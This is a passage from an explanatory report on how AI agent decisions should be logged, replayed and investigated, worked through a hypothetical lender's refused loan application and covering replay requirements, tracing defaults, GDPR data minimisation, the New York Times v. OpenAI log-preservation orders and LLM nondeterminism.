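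Incident reports could contain redacted extracts, and investigators could get the fuller log on request. Ezell and colleagues accept limits on how long developers keep these records, with extensions for investigations and for riskier uses such as financial decisions.

The advice is sensible for an agent whose failures nobody can predict. But the framework produces hypotheses to check, and its one full case study relies on public information, so it is still unclear how often a complete log would be enough to choose between those hypotheses.

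### Mahale's levels and requirements

Mahale wants enough detail to run a decision again with one step changed. The specification has four levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

- **L0** is what the AI Act asks for: technical documentation, plus a log as detailed as the provider chooses to make it.
- **L1** lets an investigator recover the steps behind one decision and put them in order.
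- **L2** lets an investigator change one step and run the rest again under the original conditions.
- **L3** is meant to support findings that can withstand a hostile reading.

L1 needs requirements R1 to R4, L2 adds R5 to R9, and L3 adds R10 to R12.

| | What to record or do | Cost, according to Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Identify the run, number its steps and note which earlier step's output each one used | Cheap |
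| R2 | Label each step by type, such as model call, tool call or retrieval | Cheap |
| R3 | Keep each step's input and output, or a fingerprint of them with the content stored elsewhere | Grows with volume |
| R4 | Keep the rule that produces the final decision, with its version | Cheap |
| R5 | Record the key behind each random choice | Free at the design stage, impossible to add later |
| R6 | Keep the probabilities of all the options the model chose from | The most expensive |
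| R7 | Record the model, software and hardware versions | Cheap |
| R8 | Declare whether each tool is safe to run again | Cheap |
| R9 | Keep the outside data each tool read, and the time it did so | Grows with volume |
| R10 | Keep the log as long as the technical documentation | A matter of policy |
| R11 | Make one company answerable for the whole run, or have all of them use a shared identifier | A matter of policy, and needs other companies |
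| R12 | Report whether each effect was positive or negative, and how many cases the analysis excluded | Cheap |

**Order and type of steps (R1, R2 and R4).** An investigator who wants to change step 3 must know what came before it and which later steps used its output. R4 also forbids a model call in the final decision rule, because random variation in that model would add noise to every measured effect. The lender could comply by treating the scoring model as one of the steps and the cut-off for refusal as the final rule.

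**Content (R3).** The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The lender could add the payslip's hash to the kind of reference it already logs, provided it can retrieve the payslip for as long as it keeps the log.

**Randomness (R5 and R6).** A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software uses a random number to pick one. If an investigator changes an early step and reruns the later ones with new random numbers, the result may change by chance. Software usually generates random numbers in sequence, so a changed step that uses two extra numbers shifts all the later ones. Under R5, the software calculates each number from a key made up of the run, the step and the repeat number, so step 6 gets the same random numbers whatever happened in step 3.

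It may also be too late to add other items in the table for a past decision, but some may survive elsewhere. The applicant probably still has the payslips, and the lender's release notes may show which version was running. Nobody else is likely to have a copy of the random numbers. The lender rents the document agent's language model, so it depends on the supplier for R5. The lender could calculate a seed from the application and step numbers and send it with each request. This would come close to R5 if the supplier's software uses the seeds it receives.

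R6 is the obvious requirement for a lender to drop, because it takes so much storage. A model may choose each token from about 100,000 options, and storing a probability for every option, at four bytes each, takes 400 kilobytes per token, or 160 megabytes for a 400-token answer. The lender's training record for payslips avoids this by storing only the probability of the chosen token. Mahale would accept a smaller set of figures that carries the same information, and concedes that leaving out R6 makes the results less precise but not impossible to obtain.

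**Software and hardware (R7).** A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same answer. Mahale cites a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which one prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 attempts, even with the temperature at zero. The answers varied because the calculation changed slightly with the load on the server. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, so a short output such as an income figure may be less affected. Without R7, an investigator can't tell whether a different result comes from the altered step or from a different machine.

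**Outside tools (R8 and R9).** A replay must skip any tool whose repeated use would affect someone outside the system, and record that it did so. The agent can safely reread an application form, but asking for payslips again would send the applicant a puzzling email eleven months later. R9 applies to data that may have changed since the decision. If the agent had looked up the applicant's debts at a credit bureau, today's figure would be the wrong one.

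**Retention, custody and reporting (R10 to R12).** R10 and R11 are meant to ensure that the record still exists and that someone can assemble all of it. R12 guards against summaries that hide opposing effects, for example when a document supports approval but also triggers a check that leads to refusal.

Mahale derived the requirements from the mathematics of replay, and no provider has tried to meet them. The cost estimates also come from reasoning rather than measurement. But half of the requirements mostly change how a provider labels its records, and those are worth adopting even if the provider never intends to replay anything.

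### A full record for application 20817

If the lender had followed this advice on 9 December 2025, and an officer had reviewed the refusal as the manual required, the record might look like this:

```
run 20817-docs | document-agent 1.9 | prompt: extract-income v12

1  13:20:04  tool call: read_form | safe to repeat
             output: income blank
2  13:20:09  tool call: request_payslips | do not repeat (sends email)
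             used: step 1
             output: payslip_1.pdf (13:58:20), payslip_2.pdf (14:01:37)
3  14:01:40  tool call: open_file | safe to repeat
             used: step 2 | input: payslip_2.pdf, hash 9c02e1
             output: text of payslip, stored in archive
4  14:01:44  model call: extract income
             used: step 3 | output: 2150
             model requested: reader-4 | responded: reader-4-2025-11-18
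             temperature: 0.2 | random key: 20817-docs/4/0
             hardware: not disclosed by supplier
5  14:01:52  tool call: check_fields | safe to repeat
             used: steps 1 and 4 | output: employer_start_date missing
6  14:02:10  tool call: send_to_scoring | do not repeat
             used: steps 4 and 5 | output: accepted for scoring
7  14:02:11  model call: credit-score 3.2
             used: step 6 | output: decline, confidence 0.81
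8  14:02:11  branch: review-rule v3
             used: step 7 | output: below 0.85, send to officer
9  15:26:40  human review: officer 14
             used: step 8 | opened: summary page only | time spent: 41 s
             output: refusal confirmed | reason: "income too low"
```

The agent received two payslips, but the log has no step in which it opened payslip_1.pdf. If the log contains every tool call, an investigator can conclude that the agent never read that file. If the payslip shows 1,000 euros a month from a second job, the applicant's income was 3,150 euros and the complaint is right about the mistake. Had the lender logged only a sample of tool calls, the missing step would not show whether the agent had read the file.

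The record doesn't show whether the higher income would have led to approval. To find out, someone would have to run credit-score 3.2 again with an income of 3,150 euros. The scoring model isn't random, so this test doesn't require the random key. A test that started from step 3 with both payslips would require it, because the language model would have to extract the income again.

Step 9 is the lender's own addition. Mahale's step types are model calls, tool calls, retrievals, memory reads and writes, and branches, none of which describes a person's decision. The log entries that Ezell and colleagues recommend don't include a reviewer's decision either. The omission is surprising because the officer was the last person who could have caught the mistake before the lender refused the loan.

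An entry for a human review should identify the reviewer and record when they acted, what they decided and why, and whether they approved or overruled the system's output. It should also record what they looked at. Officer 14's typed reason repeats what the model's output implied, but the other fields show that the officer spent 41 seconds on a summary and opened neither payslip, so the review had little chance of catching the error.

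Staff may object to a log that times them. Aviation investigators may use what they collect about a major accident only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues describe a similar separation inside safety-critical companies, which encourages staff to speak openly. If officer 14's manager used the 41 seconds in a performance review, officers would soon learn to leave the page open for longer.

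### What tracing tools capture by default

Many companies already use tracing software, which follows a request through each program that handles it. Two sets of shared field names from OpenTelemetry apply here: *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* for whole agent runs, and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* for single model calls. A span is the record of one operation. As the conventions stood in April 2026, the default record for step 4 would look something like this:

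```
operation: chat | conversation: 20817-docs | start: 14:01:44
model requested: reader-4 | responded: reader-4-2025-11-18
temperature: 0.2 | input tokens: 1460 | output tokens: 4 | ended: stop
```

This is useful for tracking costs, speed and model versions. An investigator might suspect from the number of input tokens that the model had received only one payslip. But the record contains neither the payslip nor the answer of 2,150 euros. Like OpenTelemetry's event records, these spans leave out messages by default. They also leave out system instructions and descriptions of the available tools, which can be large. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that even the most mature of these tracing libraries, the one for OpenAI's models, captures prompts and answers only if the developer switches this on.

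| | Agent runs and model calls in OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|
| Agent name and version, both model names, temperature, token counts | Standard fields |
| Random seed | Standard field, if the request included one |
| Inputs, outputs, system instructions, tool descriptions | Only if the operator opts in |
| Probabilities of the tokens | No field |
| A person's approval or override | No field |

Mahale believes most tracing software already delivers L1. That seems too generous for these defaults, because L1 includes R3, which requires keeping each step's content. A trace also normally links a step to the program that called it, which may differ from the step whose output it used. If one program called every step in the lender's record, the trace wouldn't show that the income sent for scoring came from step 4.

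The lender can switch content capture on and add its own fields for human review, but other companies' tools may not recognise those fields. The shared names may change too. OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. By 21 August they were still marked as in development and had no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). For now, a company that uses them should record which version it followed.

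### Complete records that answer no legal question

A log can include every action and still lack the fact a court needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives the example of two agents in one company. The first is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the second is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log shows that each acted within its permissions. The legal question is whether information from the documents ended up in a message, which a list of permitted actions doesn't show.

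Janssen argues that investigators can answer a yes-or-no question of this kind from a record only if it labels each event with a legal category, such as "confidential deal information", and states how the relevant events are related, for instance that the message derived from the document. Without this information, they could use a tamper-proof log to establish only that nobody had changed it.

Whether a person was able to intervene is another of Janssen's examples. Step 9 of the lender's record shows that officer 14 confirmed the refusal, but not that the officer could have done anything else. Perhaps officer 14 was a trainee with no power to overrule the model. Or perhaps the lender's software had emailed the refusal at 14:03, more than an hour before the review. Janssen would add the reviewer's authority at that moment and the time available to use it:

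```
event type    human oversight of a credit decision
reviews       step 7
authority     officer 14 may overrule refusals up to 10,000 EUR
valid         2025-09-01 to 2026-08-31
window        opened 14:02:11 | closed 15:30:00 (refusal sent)
```

An investigator can use these lines to establish that the officer had the power and the time to reverse the decision. The lines don't show that the review was careful, and they could be false, for example if a colleague had used officer 14's account. Janssen accepts this and claims only that the two elements are necessary. The argument also excludes questions about patterns, such as whether the lender treats one ethnic group worse than another, which need records from many cases.

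Parts of the argument are nearly true by definition. Janssen assumes a basic log that lacks certain information and shows that the log can't be used to answer questions that depend on that information. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial if companies' real logs already contain the labels and relations.

A planned experiment would test this by giving three expert panels the same cases. One panel would get only an action log, another would also get the links between events, and the third would get the links and the legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. Janssen hasn't yet recruited the panels.

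The relations seem more important to record than the labels. A lawyer can recognise a payslip as personal data a year later, but may be unable to work out what officer 14 had the power to do on a particular afternoon, because staff change roles and many permission systems store only the current settings. The lender should copy the officer's permissions into the record at each review.

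## The data-protection view: record less and delete it sooner

The full record of application 20817 would contain the applicant's income, debts and payslips, and the time a loan officer spent on the case, which was 41 seconds. The lender receives 50,000 applications a year, so it would soon hold records like this on more than 100,000 people. Data-protection advocates want the lender to collect much less and to delete most of what it collects as soon as it can.

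Payslips contain personal information besides salary. A German one usually shows whether the employee pays church tax, which reveals something about their religion. Others list sick pay or deductions for an unpaid debt. If the lender logs everything that passes through its document agent, it stores these details and whatever applicants write to explain a gap in their employment, such as an illness or a divorce, even though the scoring model uses none of this.

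A thief who copied the lender's log would get every record in it. Six months of logs cover 25,000 applications and five years cover 250,000, so keeping records longer exposes more people. Logging software can also help attackers break in. Chappidi and colleagues cite Log4j, a popular logging program with a flaw, discovered in 2021, that let attackers take over a server by getting it to log specially written text.

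People inside the company may also find new uses for a log. Payslips kept to check the document agent also show who works where and how much they earn, which a marketing department would want to know. CNIL (2026), the French data-protection authority, raised a related concern in a draft recommendation on session replay, software that records everything a visitor does on a website. Site owners who have this software may have an incentive to turn on settings that reveal more about visitors.

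### Minimisation and storage limitation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any log with entries about identifiable people. Article 5 contains three principles that matter here:

- Purpose limitation means collecting personal data for specified purposes and not using it later in ways that are incompatible with them.
- Data minimisation means that the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.
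- Storage limitation means keeping data in a form that identifies people for no longer than the purposes require.

All three depend on the purpose, so the lender has to specify one before it records anything, and possible future usefulness does not count. Ramos and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for reinforcement-learning data, storing complete episodes without assuming how anyone will use them. The GDPR relaxes its rules somewhat for scientific research, but a lender tuning its credit limits would struggle to qualify.

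For a log of loan applications, the principles might work out like this:

| Purpose | What the lender needs | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring drift | Incomes, debts and model versions for many applicants | Names, payslips, messages |
| Checking calibration | Confidence and repayment, linked until the outcome arrives | Names, payslips, messages |
| Answering a complaint | One applicant's figures, documents and review | Everything irrelevant to the decision, such as church tax |

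Once the engineers have calculated what share of December's applicants fell into each income band, they no longer need the individual incomes for that chart. The shares (30%, 30% and 40%) don't identify anyone, so the engineers can keep them indefinitely.

CNIL also has a recommendation on logging. Bidault (2023) summarises its standard advice as keeping logs for six months to a year, provided they include no personal data from the main processing operation. This suits a security log, which records who opened or changed a file, much better than a prediction record. The engineers' version of the prediction record fails the condition because it includes the applicant's income and debts. Even the lender's one-line entry arguably fails, because "decline" is a fact about the applicant. The lender may still keep these records, but it would have to justify the period itself instead of relying on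 CNIL's range.

CNIL's advice on software that inspects employees' web traffic is stricter about content. Companies should not keep the content of requests unless they detect something malicious, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. Under an equivalent rule, the lender would keep the full text of an agent's run only if it detected a problem. But the misread payslip set off no alarm, so the lender would have deleted the evidence.

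Recording everything by default is risky under the GDPR. In 2024 the French data-protection authority, CNIL, sanctioned Cosmospace, a telephone clairvoyance company, partly because it systematically recorded calls in full, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. A lender that kept full transcripts of every agent run would need a stronger justification than Cosmospace had for its recordings.

datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog, points out that the AI Act's minimum retention period helps a company show that keeping its logs is necessary. But Article 12 doesn't require a credit-scoring log to contain payslips, so the minimum period is a weak argument for including them.

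### What happens to the people being logged

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners from 21 countries about how record-keeping affected their organisations. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They screened 400 working professionals with software development experience to find those who had also used or managed algorithmic systems, and stopped when 100 had completed the full survey.

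| Answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| The organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Employees have tried to evade record-keeping or push back against it | 23% |
| Potential reuse of the data is a concern | 18% |
| The organisation must record things it would prefer not to | 16% |
| It fails to record things it should, or would like to | 15% |

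Some participants described colleagues who became less active or "depressed and less focused". One reported that people changed records en masse to meet performance targets, then changed them back after the audit. Monitoring can therefore make records less accurate, which is a problem for anyone who wants fuller logs. A company could catch the changes by logging every edit, but then it would be monitoring its staff even more closely.

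The survey is decent evidence that evasion happens, but it doesn't reliably show how often. The participants chose to join a paid research site, nobody checked their accounts of their work, and most had no more than five years' experience. Each answered for a whole organisation. Even for a random sample of 100, the 23% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The answers also don't all support recording less. Almost as many participants thought their organisation recorded too little as said it had to record too much. Of the 58 who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive. Chappidi and colleagues suspect that so few people worried about reuse because organisations haven't thought enough about it. Another possible reason is that some of the logs contain nothing anyone would want to reuse.

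### The ChatGPT logs in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

A court can stop a company from deleting logs it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers later brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted to see ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work, but OpenAI was deleting conversations at users' request.

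In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of ChatGPT's output logs. On 13 May Wang ordered the company to start keeping every output log it would normally have deleted, separately from its other data. When denying OpenAI's request to reconsider, Wang returned to a hypothetical user who had used ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete the chats. If many users did this, the surviving logs would understate the copying. Judge Sidney Stein accepted this reasoning on 26 June, calling it a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

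The order affected many people outside the case. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as companies whose software used OpenAI's models through its API. Enterprise and education accounts were exempt. The order extended to data that people had a statutory right to have erased, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. OpenAI objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. According to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), Wang replied at a hearing that the order was "not forever".

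The preservation order lasted about four and a half months. The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue preserving the output of certain accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

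The publishers also wanted to read conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. They first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and later accepted a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, but Wang ordered it to, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Stein considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls had been wiretapped, because the users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. That reasoning could also apply to loan applicants, who hand over their payslips voluntarily in the sense that they could go without the loan.

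The account of what happened next comes mostly from a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), who had reason to describe OpenAI's conduct unfavourably. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers also learned that by June 2023 OpenAI had assembled 78 million conversations already stripped of personal details. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

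In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, some in breach of the May order, and replaced about a tenth of the agreed sample with other conversations. *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (24matins, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users. OpenAI's own timeline of the case, which runs to 30 October, includes no ruling on the request. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the court had also not yet decided whether training on the articles was lawful.

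The case gives the lender a good reason to decide early what not to record. A court can't order it to hand over payslip text that it never logged or that it deleted on a normal schedule before any dispute arose. Once it expects a lawsuit, deleting relevant records can bring penalties. Removing personal details at that stage is also slow. On 14 November 2025, the day on which the publishers had demanded the 20 million conversations, OpenAI (2025) told the court that it needed until the end of the month to finish de-identifying them.

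### What each technique costs an investigator

The lender can keep a useful log without storing everything in readable form. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises companies that find full prompts too sensitive to store either a redacted version or a hash with the time, user and model. Suppose the applicant behind 20817 is called J. Moreau and has jobs at a café and a builder's. The two payslips could appear in the log in any of these forms:

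```
             payslip_1.pdf                     payslip_2.pdf
full text    J. Moreau, Café Linde, 1,000 EUR  J. Moreau, Nordbau, 2,150 EUR
redacted     [NAME], [COMPANY], [AMOUNT]       [NAME], [COMPANY], [AMOUNT]
pseudonyms   P-731, E-588, 1,000 EUR           P-731, E-204, 2,150 EUR
hashes       41d7b8...                         9c02e1...
features     files received: 2 | files opened: 1 | income band: 2,000 to 3,500 EUR
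```

**Redaction** removes the sensitive words, but here it also makes the two payslips look identical, so an investigator can't tell whether they come from two jobs or from two months at the same job. Numbered labels, such as [COMPANY 1] and [COMPANY 2], would preserve the difference and reveal very little. The publishers had a similar problem with the ChatGPT logs, because even the second version still hid some of their own names and web addresses, which they needed to search for.

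Pseudonyms replace each name with a code, and the lender stores the list matching codes to names separately. An investigator loses almost nothing as long as the list exists, because the figures are unchanged and every record about P-731 can still be linked. If the lender deletes the list, it may be unable to find the record when Moreau complains.

The protection is fairly weak, however, and the GDPR still counts pseudonymised data as personal data. The lender receives about 137 applications on an average day, so a colleague who knew when Moreau applied and the exact pay from Nordbau could probably pick out the right record without the list.

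**Hashes** let the lender check whether a file is the one it processed, without keeping the file. If Moreau still has both PDFs, the lender can hash them, see that only payslip_2.pdf matches the file the agent opened, and find the missing 1,000 euros in the other. But if Moreau has lost the PDFs, the lender can't recover their contents from the hashes. A new scan of the same paper payslip won't match, because it is a different file.

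Hashing is a poor way to hide short, guessable values. If the log contained the hash of a monthly income in whole euros, a thief could hash every number from 0 to 10,000 and find the match in well under a second. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, unless the thief also gets the key.

**Derived features** are facts that the lender calculates from the content and stores in its place. The income band in the example is useless to an investigator, because the wrong income of 2,150 euros and the right one of 3,150 fall into the same band. The two file counts expose the mistake and reveal almost nothing about Moreau. They are probably the best entry in the log, but the lender would have them only if an engineer had thought to count opened files before the mistake happened. If the agent had opened both payslips and misread one, the counts would have looked normal.

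### Agreements to store nothing

The lender's document agent runs on a supplier's language model, so the supplier may hold a second copy of every payslip. Some suppliers offer zero data retention, under which they process each request without storing its content. OpenAI normally removes API content from its logs after 30 days, but says it never logs the inputs or outputs of business API customers with such an agreement. The preservation order of May 2025 didn't affect these customers, because OpenAI had none of their content to preserve.

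An agreement like this removes the supplier's copy and leaves the lender free to keep its own, which is sensible if the lender does keep one. If the lender relies on the supplier's log, or assumes that "zero retention" settles the whole question of logging, nobody will be able to reconstruct what the model received on 9 December 2025.

The supplier also loses its means of investigating faults. Privacy controls already limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read during the Claude faults of August 2025. With zero retention, the supplier would have no conversations to look up, and a customer who wanted help would have to send its own copy.

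### The people harmed need the record too

Deleting a log protects Moreau from thieves and curious employees, but it also protects the lender if Moreau complains. If the lender had deleted everything about the application after six months, it could have answered the complaint in November 2026 by truthfully saying that it no longer had any evidence of a mistake.

Recording less or deleting records sooner can also hide unfair treatment of whole groups. Chappidi and colleagues mention a face-recognition system used by police in South Wales which, to protect privacy, deleted images of people it didn't recognise. Without those images, it was harder to assess whether the system treated people fairly. A lender that keeps records only of approved loans would have the same trouble showing that its refusals were fair.

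The GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate" as well as limited, so it doesn't favour the smallest possible log. A record too thin to answer a complaint is arguably inadequate if answering complaints is one of its purposes. People also have a right to obtain the data a company holds about them. Under Article 18, they can require the company to keep data they need for a legal claim, even if the company no longer needs it. Swiss law treats logging as a form of data protection. Guidance from the FDPIC, the Swiss data-protection authority, quotes a rule that logs must identify who processed personal data and when.

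The same rule also limits what the log may be used for. The log has to be separate from the system that holds the data, and only people who check data protection or security may see it, and only for those checks. The lender could similarly split its records. Engineers would get incomes, outputs and versions under pseudonyms, while the payslips and the details of the officer's review would go into a complaints file. The lender's own rules could then forbid managers to use the officer's 41 seconds in a performance review and forbid the marketing department to open the file.

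This seems better than either keeping everything in one log or deleting it all early, but some risk remains. Purpose limits don't stop a thief, and a court can override them, as happened when a preservation order required OpenAI to keep chats it had promised users it would delete. Only deletion protects against both, so the complaints file should hold only what is needed to settle a complaint: the figures the model used, the files it opened and what the officer did.

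Moreau's right under Article 18 is also limited. Moreau can use it to stop the lender from deleting a record, but only by asking beforehand, and people who don't suspect a mistake have no reason to ask.

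## Does a fuller log reveal why a decision was made?

Deleting a detailed log costs the lender little if the log would never have explained the decision. Investigators want detail because they expect it to provide an explanation, but this expectation combines three claims:

- The log shows what happened.
- The log lets someone run the decision again.
- The log identifies the cause.

The full record of application 20817 is good evidence that the document agent received two payslips and opened only one. Rerunning the decision requires more than this record, including both payslips and the same language model. Identifying the cause also requires testing whether credit-score 3.2 would decline an applicant with 3,150 euros a month. If it would, the agent's mistake wasn't why Moreau was declined.

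Even a perfect replay doesn't show whether the lender decided properly. Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that many logging systems store enough to repeat a decision but too little to judge it. Solozobov's example is a payment with a fraud score of 0.72, just under the 0.75 at which a person would review it. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, a replay will produce 0.72 again but won't show whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that kind of payment.

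### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A replay with one step changed is hard to interpret unless an unchanged replay gives the original result. Unchanged replays of language models often give different results, even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token instead of sampling at random.

The 80 different answers that Mahale cites come from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), which describes giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times. The most common answer appeared 78 times. The answers were identical until the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

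The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up a huge number of values for each token. The rounding errors are usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

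Thinking Machines Lab attributes the changing order mainly to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for a small batch than for a large one. The common explanation, that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same chip, gave exactly the same result every time. Because the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, the figure that the document agent read from Moreau's payslip could depend, very slightly, on how many other people were using the same model at 14:01:44.

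*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested several hardware and software settings and found that rounding differences affect reasoning models especially strongly. These models write a long text before they answer, so a rounding difference in the first few tokens can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different answer. The number and version of the graphics chips also made a difference.

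The remedy is to rewrite the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all thousand answers about Feynman were identical. It makes the model slower: in a test with a smaller model, a thousand short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how its developers built the same approach into SGLang, a program for running language models. The guarantee holds only on the same hardware and software, so the lender would need to store or control quite a few things:

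| What could differ in a replay | What to store or control |
|---|---|
| The model's input | The exact tokens, including instructions and tool descriptions |
| The model | Its version, and continued access to that version |
| Random choices | The temperature and the random key |
| The load on the server | Software that gives the same result for any batch size |
| The machine | Chip and software versions, and access to the same ones |
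| Outside information | A copy of what each tool returned, with the time |

Several rows require access as well as a record. The lender's log records the model that responded as reader-4-2025-11-18, but the supplier has since updated it. If the old version is no longer available, a replay in November 2026 would test a different model from the one that processed Moreau's application.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun similarly argue that what an investigation can establish depends on the investigator's access. A company that rents a model can replay the parts it controls, such as its own tools and document searches. The model's owner can also examine the weights and training data. A regulator who has only inputs and outputs may have to build a substitute model and study that, which supports much weaker conclusions. They add that outsiders have no established way to verify which version of a model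 gave an answer.

If the old version is still available but the lender can't control the server, it can at least measure how much the output varies between identical runs. Suppose it reruns the extraction a hundred times unchanged and gets 2,150 euros in 98 of them. It then adds the second payslip and gets 3,150 euros in 96. The difference is far larger than the variation between unchanged runs, so the missing payslip clearly matters. Mahale proposes that investigators shouldn't report any effect smaller than the variation they get by replaying the original.

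### A replay can blame the wrong step

Mahale built a small artificial chain of four steps to test whether replay identifies the step that mattered. Each step produces a 0 or a 1. Call them A, B, C and D:

- A is a coin toss that affects nothing.
- B is a coin toss that stands for retrieving a document.
- C is another coin toss that affects nothing.
- D is a tool call that copies B's result 90% of the time and reverses it the other 10%.

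The outcome is the average of B and D. B is the decisive step because it affects the outcome both directly and through D. In the recorded run, A was 0 and the other three were 1, so the outcome was 1.

To measure a step's effect, an investigator reruns it many times and compares the average new outcome with the recorded one. The result depends on what happens to the later steps. Suppose they also run again, with fresh random numbers. When the investigator reruns A, B gets a new coin toss, D follows B, and the average outcome falls to 0.5. The measured effect of A is −0.50, although A does nothing and the whole drop came from B's new toss. Rerunning B also gives −0.50. Mahale proves that the measured effects of A and B match in every possible run of this chain, so an investigator can't separate them by running more replays.

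Now suppose the later steps reuse their recorded random numbers. Rerunning A leaves B, C and D unchanged, so A's effect is 0. Rerunning B gives 1 half the time and 0 the other half. D copies B, so the average outcome is 0.5 and B's effect is still −0.50.

| Step | Role | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with recorded randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 |
| B | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
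| C | Irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 |
| D | Tool call that acts on B | −0.05 | −0.05 |

One of Mahale's twelve requirements is to record the key behind each random choice. Without that key, the lender can still rerun its document agent, but the lender may blame a step that had no influence on the decision.

The exception is the roughly one run in ten in which D's random number makes it reverse B. Suppose B was 1 and D was 0, so the outcome was 0.5. If the investigator reruns B and reuses D's random number, D reverses the new value too. One of them is always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome stays at 0.5 and B's measured effect is exactly 0, the same as for the irrelevant steps. Yet B does matter in these runs, because the outcome shifts by 0.25 on average if the investigator holds D's result fixed and changes only B.

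The cancellation is exact because B's direct and indirect routes count equally. If they counted 60% and 40%, B's effect in such a run would be −0.10. A real system is unlikely to balance two routes exactly, but if they nearly balance, an important step's effect could still be too small to distinguish from noise. This method always gives an irrelevant step an effect of zero, but it can also give zero to a step that mattered.

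Rerunning a step that isn't random can't reveal its effect on the decision. The lender's scoring model gives the same answer every time for the same input, so its measured effect is zero, even though it refused the loan. To measure the model's effect, the investigator has to change its input.

Reusing randomness is also harder with a real language model than with coin tosses. Suppose a model chooses between three words with probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. The software gives each word a share of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability. The second word covers 0.10 to 0.60, so a random number of 0.15 selects it. The investigator then changes a document earlier in the run, and the probabilities become 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The same 0.15 now selects the first word, although the second is as probable as before.

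Averaged over all possible random numbers, the two runs would pick the same word 80% of the time. A better method of matching them reaches 90%, the highest rate possible when a tenth of the probability has moved. It needs both full sets of probabilities, which is why Mahale wants providers to keep the probability of every option, not only the chosen one. When 18% of the probability has moved, the better method makes the runs agree 82% of the time for any vocabulary. In Mahale's calculations, reusing the random number made them agree between 63% and 0.4% of the time, for vocabularies of 32 to 100,000 options.

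All of these results come from synthetic chains and invented probabilities. Mahale hasn't run the method on a language model, and nobody knows how often a decisive step would show no effect in a real agent's run.

### Two reasonable answers to "which step?"

Mahale also applied an earlier rule, proposed by Jaineet Shah, to the same chain. Shah's rule assigns blame to the last step whose effect still differs from zero. It selected D in all 60 runs, while Mahale's method selected B in 52 of them. Neither result is wrong, because Shah's rule identifies when the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's method identifies the step whose own choice made the most difference.

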